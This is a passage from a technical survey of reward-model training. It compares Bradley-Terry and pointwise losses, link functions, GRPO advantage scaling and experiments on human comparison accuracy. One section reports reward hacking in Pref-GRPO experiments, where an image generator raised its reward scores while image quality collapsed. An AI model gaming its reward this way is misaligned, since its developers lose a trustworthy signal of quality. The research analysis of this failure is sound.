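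This is the best theoretical support for learning from order when the label distribution is unknown. But the number of correctly ordered pairs changes in jumps as the weights change, so training has no slope to follow. *Exact Computation of Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator* (2020) uses mixed integer programming, a form of exact search, to find the best weights. The Bradley-Terry loss replaces the jumps with a smooth curve, which suits neural networks but adds an assumption about noise that Han's method doesn't make. Neither his guarantee nor the figure of 0.864 automatically applies to a large reward model.

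### Pairwise and pointwise training in practice

Search engines were an early large-scale use of pairwise training. In 2005, Microsoft researchers introduced RankNet, a neural network trained on pairs of graded results for the same query, with a logistic loss on the difference between the scores it gave them. Its successor, LambdaRank, weighted each pair by how much swapping the two results would change the quality of the whole list, so errors near the top mattered more. LambdaMART applied the same idea to decision trees. The weights usually depended on the relevance grades as well as the positions, which restored some of the information about the size of grade differences that a plain pairwise loss discards.

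In *Pairwise versus Pointwise Ranking*, Melnikov, Gupta and colleagues (2016) ran a controlled comparison of the two methods on TripAdvisor's hotel rankings. They sampled short rankings from the list of 363 Berlin hotels, trained linear models on them, and predicted the rankings of hotels in four other German cities. The pairwise model used logistic regression on every pair. The pointwise model used linear regression, with r/(n + 1) as the target for a hotel in position r of a ranking of n hotels. They scored the predictions with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when every pair is in the right order and −1 when every pair is reversed.

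| Sampling of Berlin hotels | Hotels per ranking | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Uniform | 20 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Uniform | 250 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Mostly top hotels | 10 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Top and bottom groups | 10 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The pairwise model performed best in every setting and was much less sensitive to how the hotels were sampled, most likely because a comparison between two hotels stays correct whichever other hotels are in the sample. By contrast, if ten of Berlin's best hotels form one ranking, the last gets a target of 10/11, as though it were near the bottom of the city.

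However, Melnikov and colleagues started with rankings and had to invent scores for the pointwise model, so their result is good evidence against treating a position in a small batch as an absolute score, but weak evidence against training on scores that judges gave. The result also comes from a single dataset, and they warn against generalising from it.

By contrast, pointwise reward models trained on human ratings beat Bradley-Terry models by a large margin in experiments by Ahrabian and colleagues. They trained a range of base models on the ratings in HelpSteer2 and on the matching comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference, and the gap was much smaller for stronger base models. As in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the two kinds of model differed in their labels as well as their loss, and the comparison data left out pairs without a clear preference. The ratings were on a five-point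 scale, so the experiments didn't test squared error on heavy-tailed scores.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that part of the gap comes from how much of the information in each label the loss uses. Their pairwise model nearly matched their pointwise model when each pair's loss was multiplied by the strength of the preference. Without this weighting, its score on RewardBench fell from 92.7% to 91.5%. Training the pointwise model further on the weighted comparisons gave 93.7%, so the two kinds of label complemented each other in this case.

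### When tiny gaps become large rewards

Scores can also cause trouble after the reward model is finished, when a developer uses it to train a generator. A popular method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each prompt, the generator produces a group of outputs and a reward model scores them. The method then computes an *advantage* for each output:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

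Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, argue that dividing by the standard deviation is dangerous when the scores are close together. Images for the same prompt often look alike and get nearly equal scores, so the standard deviation is tiny and dividing by it turns trivial gaps into large advantages. They call this an *illusory advantage*, which can lead to *reward hacking*, where the scores keep rising while the quality falls. When they trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on scores from the reward model HPSv2, the images became oversaturated and quality collapsed after about 160 steps. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

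Pref-GRPO replaces each image's score with its win rate against the rest of the group, using a separate model to compare every pair of images. It then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation as before.

On UniGenBench, a benchmark Wang, Li and colleagues built to test whether images follow their prompts, the original generator scored 61.30. Training on UnifiedReward's scores raised this to 63.62, and Pref-GRPO reached 69.46. The score for rendering text rose from 34.44 under UnifiedReward to 47.13 under Pref-GRPO. On GenEval, a benchmark from other researchers, the overall score rose from 67.28 to 70.53. Pref-GRPO also did best on three measures of image quality that no method had used for training.

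Their most informative experiment kept UnifiedReward as the judge but converted its scores into win rates. This greatly reduced the dark drift, which suggests that much of the instability came from how GRPO used the scores. But the UniGenBench score rose from 63.62 to 64.32, which is 0.70 points of the full 5.84-point gain. The rest came with the switch to a different reward model that compares images directly, so it may be due to a better judge as much as to asking for comparisons instead of scores.

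The explanation for the stability is less convincing than the result. A smaller standard deviation makes the divisor smaller, but the gaps being divided are smaller too, so the advantages in any group end up with a standard deviation of 1 whether they came from scores or from win rates. For example, three images with scores of 0.700, 0.701 and 0.702 get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 under both methods.

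Adding a clearly better image, with a score of 0.750, shows what win rates do change:

| Score | Advantage from scores | Win rate | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | −0.62 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 0.701 | −0.58 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 0.702 | −0.53 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 0.750 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.34 |

The scores keep the three similar images close together and clearly reward the best one. Strict win rates space all four evenly, so a difference of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.048. The image with a score of 0.702 gets a positive advantage, although it is barely better than the worst one. If gaps of 0.001 are noise, win rates make the illusory advantage larger in this group.

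Treating differences below 0.01 as ties, with half a win for each side, would mostly fix this. The first three images would each have a win rate of a third and an advantage of −0.58, and the best image would have an advantage of 1.73. These are almost exactly the advantages computed from the scores.

Win rates may also help by limiting the advantage an outlier can get. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above seven similar ones can get an advantage of up to 2.65 with raw scores, but at most 1.53 with win rates when there are no ties. An image that exploits a flaw in the reward model therefore gains no more than any other image that beats the rest of its group. This would explain why converting UnifiedReward's own scores to win rates made training more stable, but the experiments don't isolate this effect.

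Wang, Li and colleagues also tested Pref-GRPO with noisy preferences. Reversing 10% of the comparisons at random lowered its UniGenBench score only to 67.92, still well above the scores of the score-based methods. Random errors are a mild test, though, because they don't consistently favour any kind of image. If a judge preferred dark images, those images would win their comparisons and training would still favour them. Pref-GRPO needed modestly more time to compute rewards, taking 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 with groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with groups of sixteen.

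### Getting the same protection from scores

If the division causes the trouble, a developer could leave it out. This keeps small gaps between scores small and requires no comparisons. *Range-GRPO* (2026) builds on Dr. GRPO, a variant that does this. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the change with a Bradley-Terry-style reward model for open-ended writing, where scores are noisy and close together. Removing the division improved the quality and diversity of the answers. It made little difference in mathematics, where each answer was either right or wrong.

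Other work supports the diagnosis without using comparisons. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's updates has a lower bound that grows as the variance of rewards within a prompt shrinks. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, found that the division made the models' probabilities too extreme, and that removing it significantly improved the forecasts without significantly changing accuracy. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains recommender systems on people's choices, describes a worst case in which the division gives one person's vote as much weight as the votes of all 40 people.

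*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the gap between the scores. Scores of 0.700 and 0.701 produce the same pair of advantages as scores of 0.1 and 0.9, so ordinary GRPO here already learns only from which response scored higher.

Wang, Li and colleagues reply that shrinking or clipping the advantages only makes each update smaller and still trains the generator toward unreliable increases in the score. That is a reasonable concern, especially over a long training run. But all their score-based baselines kept the division, so their results don't show that win rates are better than undivided scores.

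A developer who does want to discard magnitudes can rank the scores directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called GOPO that replaces each reward with its rank in the group. The argument for it is that a reward model trained on comparisons has only learned which answer is better, so its gaps may mean different things in different places. *HumorGen* (2026), which trains models to write jokes, tested a similar formula. For the output ranked i out of G,

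advantage = 1 − 2(i − 1)/(G − 1)

If there are no ties, this equals twice the win rate minus 1, so the win rates that Wang, Li and colleagues derived from UnifiedReward were already a rank transformation of scores. *HumorGen* initially kept the magnitudes of its heavily skewed scores because ranks would discard information about how strongly judges preferred one joke to another.

Pointwise losses can provide similar protection when training the reward model. Absolute error, which targets the median, is a special case of the *quantile loss*. The quantile loss can penalize overestimates and underestimates differently, so that minimizing it predicts a chosen percentile of the labels. Medians also keep their order under any increasing relabelling, as they did for items A and B. The Huber loss doesn't guarantee this because its threshold is a distance on the rating scale.

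This protection makes less efficient use of the data when the noise is well behaved. For normal data, the median is only 64% efficient, compared with 95.5% for a rank test that uses every pair. *Deep regression learning with optimal loss function* (2023) criticizes the usual robust losses more generally for using data inefficiently. It proposes basing the loss on a likelihood estimated from the data, which would adapt to the noise instead of assuming a particular distribution.

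For ratings with a few categories, *ordinal regression* is probably the closest pointwise counterpart to a comparison model. It estimates a latent value v(x) for each item and a threshold tₖ above each rating k:

P(rating ≤ k) = F(tₖ − v(x))

The ordered probit model from the happiness debate is the version in which F is the normal cumulative curve. The thresholds can be any distance apart, so the step from 6 to 7 needn't equal the step from 3 to 4. Calling the top category 20 instead of 7 doesn't change the model. It still assumes a shape for F, much as Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic curve.

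Ordinal regression can also fit separate thresholds for each judge, which handles strict and lenient judges if each rates enough items and the batches overlap or are comparable. Ordinal regression on scores can therefore deal with skew, outliers and uneven scales, as comparisons do. The remaining advantage of comparisons is that they collect new information, since a judge who rated two answers equally may still prefer one when asked to choose.

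## The noise assumption inside comparison models

Like ordinal regression, comparison models need a curve for the noise. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, writes their general form as

P(i beats j) = F(vᵢ − vⱼ)

where F is the link function, logistic in the Bradley-Terry model and normal in the Thurstone model. Nobody observes F, so a developer who uses the Bradley-Terry loss is assuming how often judges pick the worse of two answers at every gap in quality.

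### Equal win rates, different distances

Suppose judges prefer one essay to another 60%, 90% or 99% of the time. Each link turns those win rates into different gaps in latent value:

| Win probability | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 3.08 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.33 | 31.82 |

All three links put the gaps in the same order. The columns have different units, so only the ratios within a column matter. The gap behind a 99% win rate is 11 times the gap behind a 60% win rate under the logistic link, 9 times under the normal link and 98 times under the Cauchy link. The Cauchy curve has such heavy tails that a much better essay still sometimes loses, so a 99% win rate requires a very large gap. The Cauchy link is an extreme choice, but Aslam, Gilani and colleagues (2012) include a Cauchy model among the published alternatives.

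The links can be tested against each other because the gap between X and Z must equal the gap between X and Y plus the gap between Y and Z. If X beats Y 90% of the time and Y beats Z 90% of the time, X should beat Z 98.8% of the time under the logistic link, 99.5% under the normal and 94.9% under the Cauchy. Separating the logistic prediction from the normal one by two standard errors would take about a thousand comparisons of X with Z, even if the other two win rates were known exactly. With 60% in place of 90%, the predictions are 69.2%, 69.4% and 68.3%, and hardly any real dataset would be large enough to distinguish them.

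In Cattelan's running example, 303 business students in Vienna compared six European universities, two at a time, as places to spend a semester abroad. If "no preference" counts as half a win for each side, London won 65.7% of its comparisons with Paris, and Paris won 71.9% of its comparisons with Stockholm. From these two results, the logistic link predicts that London would win 83.1% of its comparisons with Stockholm, the normal link 83.8% and the Cauchy link 79.8%. The actual figure was 85.6%. This slightly favours the two common links, but the Cauchy prediction is only about two standard errors away.

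Stern (1990), in *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, shows how closely the two common models, Bradley-Terry and Thurstone, are related. In Stern's setup, two players score points at different steady rates, and the first to reach r points wins. If r is 1, the chance of winning follows the Bradley-Terry model, and as r grows it approaches Thurstone's. Most people would struggle to say which value of r describes a judge reading two essays, so it isn't surprising that the two models usually fit about equally well, as Hamilton and colleagues remarked. However, a later section describes willingness-to-pay data that don't fit the logistic curve.

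Adams and Messick, in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, report that critics of Thurstone considered his assumption of normal noise untestable. The psychologist S. S. Stevens called it "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales". With two items the critics are right, because any link function can reproduce a single win rate given a suitable gap between the items' scores.

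With three or more items, they are only partly right. *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980) reviews the condition for models in which every item has independent noise of the same shape. Two such models make the same predictions for pairs if and only if the difference between two noise terms has the same distribution in both, apart from its unit. Enough comparisons would therefore reveal the link, but not always the noise that produced it. Several kinds of noise lead to the logistic link, so a good Bradley-Terry fit doesn't confirm Hamilton and colleagues' account of judges who respond to the strongest of many stimuli. The normal model is the only known exception, because no other noise distribution reproduces all its predictions for pairs. Yellott also notes that asking people to choose the best of three items would, in principle, distinguish all the familiar noise distributions.

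### The closest Bradley-Terry model

If the logistic link is wrong, unlimited data won't make the Bradley-Terry model right, but they will make it settle somewhere. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out where. Let pᵢⱼ be the true probability that i beats j, qᵢⱼ the model's prediction, and wᵢⱼ the share of all comparisons that involve this pair. With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry loss equals

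L = constant + Σ wᵢⱼ [pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ) + (1 − pᵢⱼ) log((1 − pᵢⱼ) / (1 − qᵢⱼ))]

The expression in square brackets is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the prediction is from the truth and is zero only when the two are equal. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences, with the most weight on the pairs that judges compared most often. If some Bradley-Terry model matches the preferences exactly, every term can be zero at once and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, the model can fit some pairs better only by fitting others worse, and the best balance depends on the weights.

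Suppose that X beats Y 60% of the time, Y beats Z 60% of the time, and X beats Z 90% of the time. No Bradley-Terry model fits all three, since the first two win rates imply that X beats Z only 69% of the time. The best fit depends on how the developer divides the comparisons among the pairs:

| Comparisons of X–Y : Y–Z : X–Z | Fitted gap between X and Z | Predicted wins of X over Y | Predicted wins of X over Z |
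|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 0 | 0.81 | 60% | 69% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 1.51 | 68% | 82% |
| 1 : 1 : 10 | 2.05 | 74% | 89% |

The judges have the same preferences in every row, but the fitted gap in the last row is two and a half times the gap in the first. More comparisons in the same proportions would make each estimate more precise but would not bring the estimates closer together.

The order is right in every row, but it can be wrong with more items. Suppose the true link is normal and a developer compares only three pairs among four essays. J is 2.0 above M and beats it 97.7% of the time. K is 1.05 above L, which is 1.05 above M, so K beats L and L beats M 85.3% of the time each. K is therefore the best essay, at 2.1 above M. But the Bradley-Terry model estimates that J is 3.76 above M and K is only 3.52 above M, so it ranks J first. The model fits all three observed win rates perfectly, so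 the developer could not detect the error from the data. Comparing J and K directly would help, since K would beat J 54% of the time.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the general result with simulated preferences. They altered a Bradley-Terry model so that no Bradley-Terry model fit the preferences exactly, but the closest one stayed the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the learned scores, relative to the closest model, fell from about 0.25 to 0.07. But the predicted win probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when the preferences followed Bradley-Terry.

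They also describe one way of collecting data that guarantees a Bradley-Terry model will fit. If the winning answer comes from one source and the losing answer comes independently from another, the preferences have Bradley-Terry form, and an answer's score is

log (probability that the winning source writes it / probability that the losing source writes it)

A developer could arrange this by using a strong model for the winners and a weak one for the losers. The fit would then be exact, but the score would measure how typical an answer is of the strong model, which may differ from quality. Editing a bad answer to produce the good one breaks the condition, because the winner then depends on the loser.

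The choice of pairs also affects how well a reward model works on new comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues trained small reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback. Training on UltraFeedback's pairs gave 82.2% accuracy, and training on the other datasets gave 74.0% to 78.4%. The two weakest datasets consisted largely of safety-related comparisons and poorly covered the differences that mattered in the test. The differences in accuracy may be due more to subject matter than to the link, but the remedy is similar, which is to collect comparisons like the ones the reward model will have to make.

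### Counting wins

A simple way to avoid choosing a link is to rank items by how many comparisons they win. If every pair is compared equally often, this gives the same order as Bradley-Terry. When each item has its own free score, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss makes each item's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. With equal numbers of comparisons per pair, items with higher scores also have more predicted wins, so the scores and the win totals are in the same order. Even if the link is badly wrong, the ranking is therefore no worse than the one from counting wins. In the example with J, K, L and M, comparing all six pairs equally often would put K first.

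This still relies on *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if X wins at least half of its comparisons with Y, X must also do at least as well as Y against every other item. Any model that uses the same increasing link for all pairs satisfies this condition, since raising an item's value improves its chances against every other item. The condition can fail when judgments of some items vary more than judgments of others, which Thurstone's general law allows.

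Take three essays, of which U is brilliant to some readers and irritating to others:

| Pair | Wins for the first essay |
|---|---|
| U against V | 55% |
| U against W | 60% |
| V against W | 95% |

Thurstone's general law produces these win rates if U has the highest latent value of the three but readers' impressions of it vary widely. A majority prefers U to each of the others. But if readers compare each pair 100 times, V wins 140 times and U only 115, because V beats W so reliably. The Bradley-Terry model also ranks V first. If the developer has readers compare U with V more than three and a half times as often as either of the other pairs, the model ranks U first instead, so its top-ranked essay depends on how the developer allocates comparisons among the pairs.

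The students' choices in Vienna are a mild example of this. More of them preferred St. Gallen to Barcelona (144) than Barcelona to St. Gallen (134), yet Cattelan's fitted Thurstone model puts Barcelona slightly higher, at 0.333 against 0.325. Barcelona did better than St. Gallen against Milan and Stockholm, and has more total wins, 708.5 to 703, counting each "no preference" as half a win. The difference is far too small to mean anything about the two universities, but it shows that a fitted score and a head-to-head vote can disagree in ordinary data.

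*Weak stochastic transitivity* is a weaker condition. It requires that if most judges prefer X to Y and most prefer Y to Z, then most prefer X to Z. U, V and W satisfy it, and so do the six universities. Cycles such as the one among answers D, E and F violate it. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 60% of the time. If every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry gives all three the same score. If the developer never compares Z with X, the model ranks X first and predicts that it would beat Z 69% of the time, when it would actually win only 40%. Leaving out a different pair would put a different item first.

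Win counts are also of little use when each item appears only once or twice. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts two uses of the Bradley-Terry model. A public leaderboard of chatbots had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, enough to estimate each model's strength from its own wins and losses. In the training data for a reward model, each answer typically appears in a single comparison, so the reward model has to learn from features that answers share.

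### When only the order matters

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need the right link if it is only used to pick the best answer. They call a reward model *order-consistent* if it ranks every pair of answers in the same order as the true reward. This is enough for best-of-N selection, which uses only the ranking.

Nobody can observe the true reward, so a developer can only check how often the reward model agrees with the judges. Sun and colleagues assume that a judge's chance of choosing correctly is at least a half and rises with the gap in true reward between the two answers, but they don't assume a particular curve for that rise. They prove that a reward model that agrees with the judges often enough also ranks most pairs correctly.

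The guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. Its error terms are adjustable, and one reasonable choice of them requires the reward model to agree with 99.9% of the judgements and the judges to be right at least 99.5% of the time on nearly all pairs. The share of pairs in the right order is then guaranteed to be at least 86%, minus the share of pairs on which the judges were right less than 99.5% of the time. Human judgements of chatbot answers are far less reliable than this guarantee requires.

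Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry with a simpler method that labels every winning answer 1 and every losing answer 0, ignores which answers were paired, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell them apart. The classifier estimates an answer's overall chance of winning, much like a win count, but it can generalise to new answers. They used six language models and two datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness, with an existing reward model as the simulated judge. They tested each method by using it to pick the best of 500 answers.

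The classifier generally did better, and its advantage grew as the labels got worse, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated judge made its errors according to a logistic curve, which is the link that Bradley-Terry assumes. The results show that a method can beat Bradley-Terry on noisy data even when the link is correct, but not what happens when the link is wrong.

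Sun and colleagues also found that comparing answers to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing answers to the same prompt. The benefit was greatest when the answers to each prompt were of similar quality, because answers to different prompts tended to be further apart in quality, so the judge made fewer mistakes. Such comparisons would be harder to collect from people, who would have to decide, for example, whether a good poem is better than a mediocre physics explanation.

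### Maximum score and maximum rank correlation

In 1975 the econometrician Charles Manski proposed the *maximum score* method for models with an unknown link. It chooses the scores that put as many of the observed comparisons as possible in the right order. Sun and colleagues use the same count, the number of comparisons on which the scores agree with the judges, to measure order consistency.

Kallus (2025) explains in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that this method allows the noise to have a different distribution for every pair, as long as its median is zero, so that the better item wins more than half the time. This assumption is enough for the method to rank the divisive essay correctly. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the order U, V, W agrees with 210 of the 300 judgements, while V, U, W agrees with only 200. Changing how often readers compare each pair wouldn't change which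 order wins, because most judgements of every pair agree with the correct order.

Maximum score gets this robustness by discarding information. It uses only which side of 50% each win rate falls on, so a 51% win rate and a 99% win rate support the same conclusion about a pair. It also needs more data to become more accurate. If the scores are a weighted sum of features, the error in the estimated weights shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons, while many other methods need only four times as many.

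Han's maximum rank correlation, which the previous section applied to scores, has that faster rate. For comparison data, it uses pairs of comparisons in which the first-listed essay won one comparison and the second-listed essay won the other. It counts how often the predicted gap, first essay minus second, is larger in the comparison that the first-listed essay won. It can therefore learn that one gap is larger than another, even when both have the same sign.

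Han's method needs the same link for all pairs. A 60% win rate must always correspond to the same gap in latent value, though the size of that gap can be unknown. The divisive essay violates this assumption because U's 60% win rate against W reflects a large gap and a lot of noise. Han's method gets more information from each comparison than Manski's because it assumes more about the judges.

Neither method can help if the median of the noise isn't zero. Suppose a short answer is better than a long one, but judges are so impressed by length that 55% choose the long one. Maximum score, Bradley-Terry and a simple vote would all put the long answer first, and more comparisons would make that ranking more certain. The comparisons alone would look the same if the long answer really were better. Pooling judges who disagree can also reverse an order, as a later section explains.

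### Semiparametric preference optimization

Knowing the order of answers from best to worst isn't always enough to train a language model. Developers usually want high rewards without letting the model drift too far from the starting model, and the best compromise depends on how much better one answer is than another. If the developer fixes how far the model may drift, stretching all the gaps between rewards by the same factor doesn't change the best compromise. Squaring positive rewards does change it, because some gaps change more than others even though the order stays the same.

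Kallus set out to find this compromise without assuming a link. The usual method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on comparisons. It treats the change in an answer's probability during training as an implied reward, and it assumes the logistic link. Kallus keeps the implied reward but lets the link be any increasing curve, in three different ways:

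- Profiled SPO (PSPO) finds the increasing curve that best fits the outcomes for the current implied rewards, improves the rewards using that curve, and repeats.
- Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO) estimates the curve by smoothing, averaging the outcomes of comparisons with similar predicted gaps. Its objective is built so that a small error in the curve causes only a much smaller error in the language model.
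- Ranking SPO (RSPO) adapts Han's method and never estimates the curve. Its practical version replaces the count of correctly ordered comparisons with a smooth logistic loss.

The sizes of gaps can be learned even when the link is unknown, because gaps have to add up. Without this constraint, any increasing transformation of the gaps would fit the win rates equally well. If X beats Y as often as Y beats Z, those two gaps must be equal under any link, so the gap between X and Z is twice as large. Any other pair with the same win rate as X and Z must then have this doubled gap too. With enough answers, one can build a scale of distances this way, though the unit remains arbitrary.

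Kallus's identification condition makes this precise. If two sets of implied rewards have gaps that are increasing transformations of each other, the rewards themselves must differ only by a common positive factor and a constant for each prompt. Kallus proves that this holds when there are at least three possible answers and the comparisons include a sufficiently rich range of gaps. A transformation m of the gaps would have to satisfy

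m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

and among increasing functions only straight lines through zero do so. The argument depends entirely on the single link. If judges are less consistent about some answers than others, equal win rates no longer imply equal gaps.

In the simulations, Kallus mixed two logistic curves, one shifted left and one shifted right by the same amount. At the largest shift, 1.5, the combined link is almost flat in the middle, so a gap of 0.5 gives a win rate of only 51%, but a gap of 2 gives 94%. Kallus ran the simulation 1,000 times, with 1,000 comparisons in each run.

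All the methods did well when there was no shift and the logistic link was correct. As the shift grew, DPO and RSPO got worse, although RSPO handled small shifts. RSPO probably got worse because its practical version uses a logistic loss. PSPO did less well overall, but its performance barely changed with the shift. OSPO had the best results throughout.

A test with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave similar but noisier results. Kallus generated two answers to each of 5,000 prompts and simulated the preferences from a reward model's scores. DPO again got worse as the link moved away from the logistic curve. This time RSPO was the most stable of the new methods, while the other two were erratic. Kallus ran only four replications and treats the results as qualitative. The simulated judge also used one link for all pairs, so the experiment does not test how the methods would handle a divisive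 answer.

Another limit of the theory, which matters for real language models, is that Kallus's guarantees assume the model being trained can represent the best compromise exactly. If it can't, each of the three methods approaches its own best approximation, and these may differ. Allowing the link to be unknown therefore doesn't remove the problem that Pukdee and colleagues described, because which available model is closest still depends on how closeness is defined.

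### Using only the sign of a preference

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) does not estimate gaps. It changes all of a model's parameters slightly in a random direction and has a judge compare the model's behaviour before and after. If the judge prefers the new behaviour, the method takes a step in that direction, and otherwise in the opposite one. With several comparisons, the majority decides the direction, regardless of its size.

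Zhang and Ying prove that this converges to a point where no small change to the model would improve it much. The link must be increasing, smooth and symmetric, with equal behaviours each winning half the time, and its slope at zero must be positive. If the link were nearly flat there, small improvements would barely change how often the better behaviour wins, and the judge would need to make many more comparisons to detect them.

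A majority vote can still favour the option with the lower mean score when behaviour varies from one attempt to the next. Suppose one version of a robot always scores 5, while another scores 6 in 60% of its attempts and 0 in the rest. The second version has a mean of only 3.6, but a judge who reliably picks the better attempt will prefer it 60% of the time. The table of ratings for items A and B shows the same conflict between means and wins. Zhang and Ying solve this by having the judge compare the average quality of two batches of attempts, though they concede that people may find this difficult with large batches.

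They tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, using a simulated judge with either a logistic or a linear link. The other methods in the table always assumed a logistic link. ZPG, an earlier method by Zhang and Ying, also tries random changes but uses the link to estimate the size of each improvement.

| Final score | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
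|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

Sign-SZPO lost about 50 points on each robot when the judge's link changed, while ZPG lost 388 on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper. With the linear link, Sign-SZPO was clearly ahead on HalfCheetah, but the two methods' confidence intervals barely overlapped on Hopper. ZPG still learned reasonably well with the wrong link. Zhang and Ying point out that its steps were usually in the right direction and wrong only in size.

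In these experiments, the judge saw one attempt by each version before every update, without batches or majority votes. Zhang and Ying think this worked because the simulated robots behave almost deterministically, so a single attempt was usually close to the average. A chatbot that gives noticeably different answers to the same prompt would probably need more comparisons.

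## How accurately people compare and how accurately they rate

How noisy a judgement is depends partly on the question asked. If people make fewer mistakes when comparing than when scoring, comparisons could be the better choice even if everyone used the rating scale in the same way. The *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, seems to rule this out. It states that no calculation on data can add information about what the data measure. Since the order of two items can be calculated from their scores, scores should be at least as informative as comparisons.

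The theorem is correct, but the argument also assumes that a judge comparing two items picks the one they would have scored higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this and found that people often compare more accurately than they score. They attribute this to people not scoring each item before comparing them.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

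Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In each, they randomly assigned 100 workers to either score items or compare them. In one experiment, half the workers estimated the ages of people in ten photographs, while the others saw the photographs in pairs and chose the older person.

To make the results comparable, Shah and colleagues used each worker's scores to order pairs of consecutive items, counting a tie as half an error. Both scores in a pair came from the same worker, so someone who guessed every age ten years too high would still get the order right.

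The draft of 2014 reported errors of 6% for comparing and 18% for scoring when workers judged the areas of circles, and 40% and 46% when they counted spelling mistakes. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, revised several figures:

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time to compare | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
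| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks had no correct answers, so "error" there means how often workers disagreed with each other.

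Comparing did better in six of the seven tasks, but most of the gaps are small. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations suggests that only the gaps for circles and piano notes are clearly larger than chance would produce. The revision lowered the error for scoring distances from 46% to 20%, which removed the draft's most dramatic result, and it reversed the result for taglines. Taglines and search results are probably the tasks most like judging a chatbot's answers, and the evidence for comparing is weak in both.

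The times are medians for a whole task. If each photograph appeared in only one pair, workers made five comparisons in 31 seconds or gave ten scores in 70 seconds, which is about 6 seconds per comparison and 7 per score. Comparing would then save time mostly because workers answered fewer questions.

### When a comparison is worth more than two scores

Comparing two items directly can be more accurate than ranking them by their scores and still provide less information, because the scores also show how far apart the items seemed. We can calculate how much more accurate a comparison must be to be as informative as the scores.

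Suppose that a judge perceives the gap g between two items with normal noise of standard deviation s, but reports only which item seemed better. *Fisher information* measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity, and in large samples the best possible estimate has a variance of one over the information. If the judge reported the noisy gap itself, the information about g would be 1/s². A report of the winner alone contains

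[φ(g/s) / s]² / (Φ(g/s) [1 − Φ(g/s)])

where φ is the normal density and Φ its cumulative curve. For items of equal value, φ(0) = 1/√(2π) and Φ(0) = 1/2, so this becomes

(1 / (2πs²)) / (1/4) = 2 / (πs²)

The comparison therefore keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in the noisy gap it is based on.

Now suppose that the judge scores both items, with independent noise of standard deviation c in each score. The difference between the scores has a variance of 2c², so its information about the gap is 1/(2c²). One comparison contains more than the two scores if

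s² < (2/π) × 2c² ≈ 1.27c²

A comparison is better than scores only if its noise variance is at least 36% lower than the variance of the difference between the scores. For instance, if each score has a noise variance of 1, the difference has a variance of 2, so the comparison's noise variance must be below 1.27.

It may seem unfair to set one comparison against two scores, since a judge who gives two scores answers two questions. With only two items, allowing the same number of answers doubles the limit on s² to 2.55c². But with more items this advantage disappears, because one score helps to place an item relative to all the others. If the judge spreads comparisons evenly over all pairs of d items of nearly equal value, the limit is

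s² < (4/π) c² × d/(d − 1)

which is 1.41c² for ten items and approaches 1.27c² as the number of items grows.

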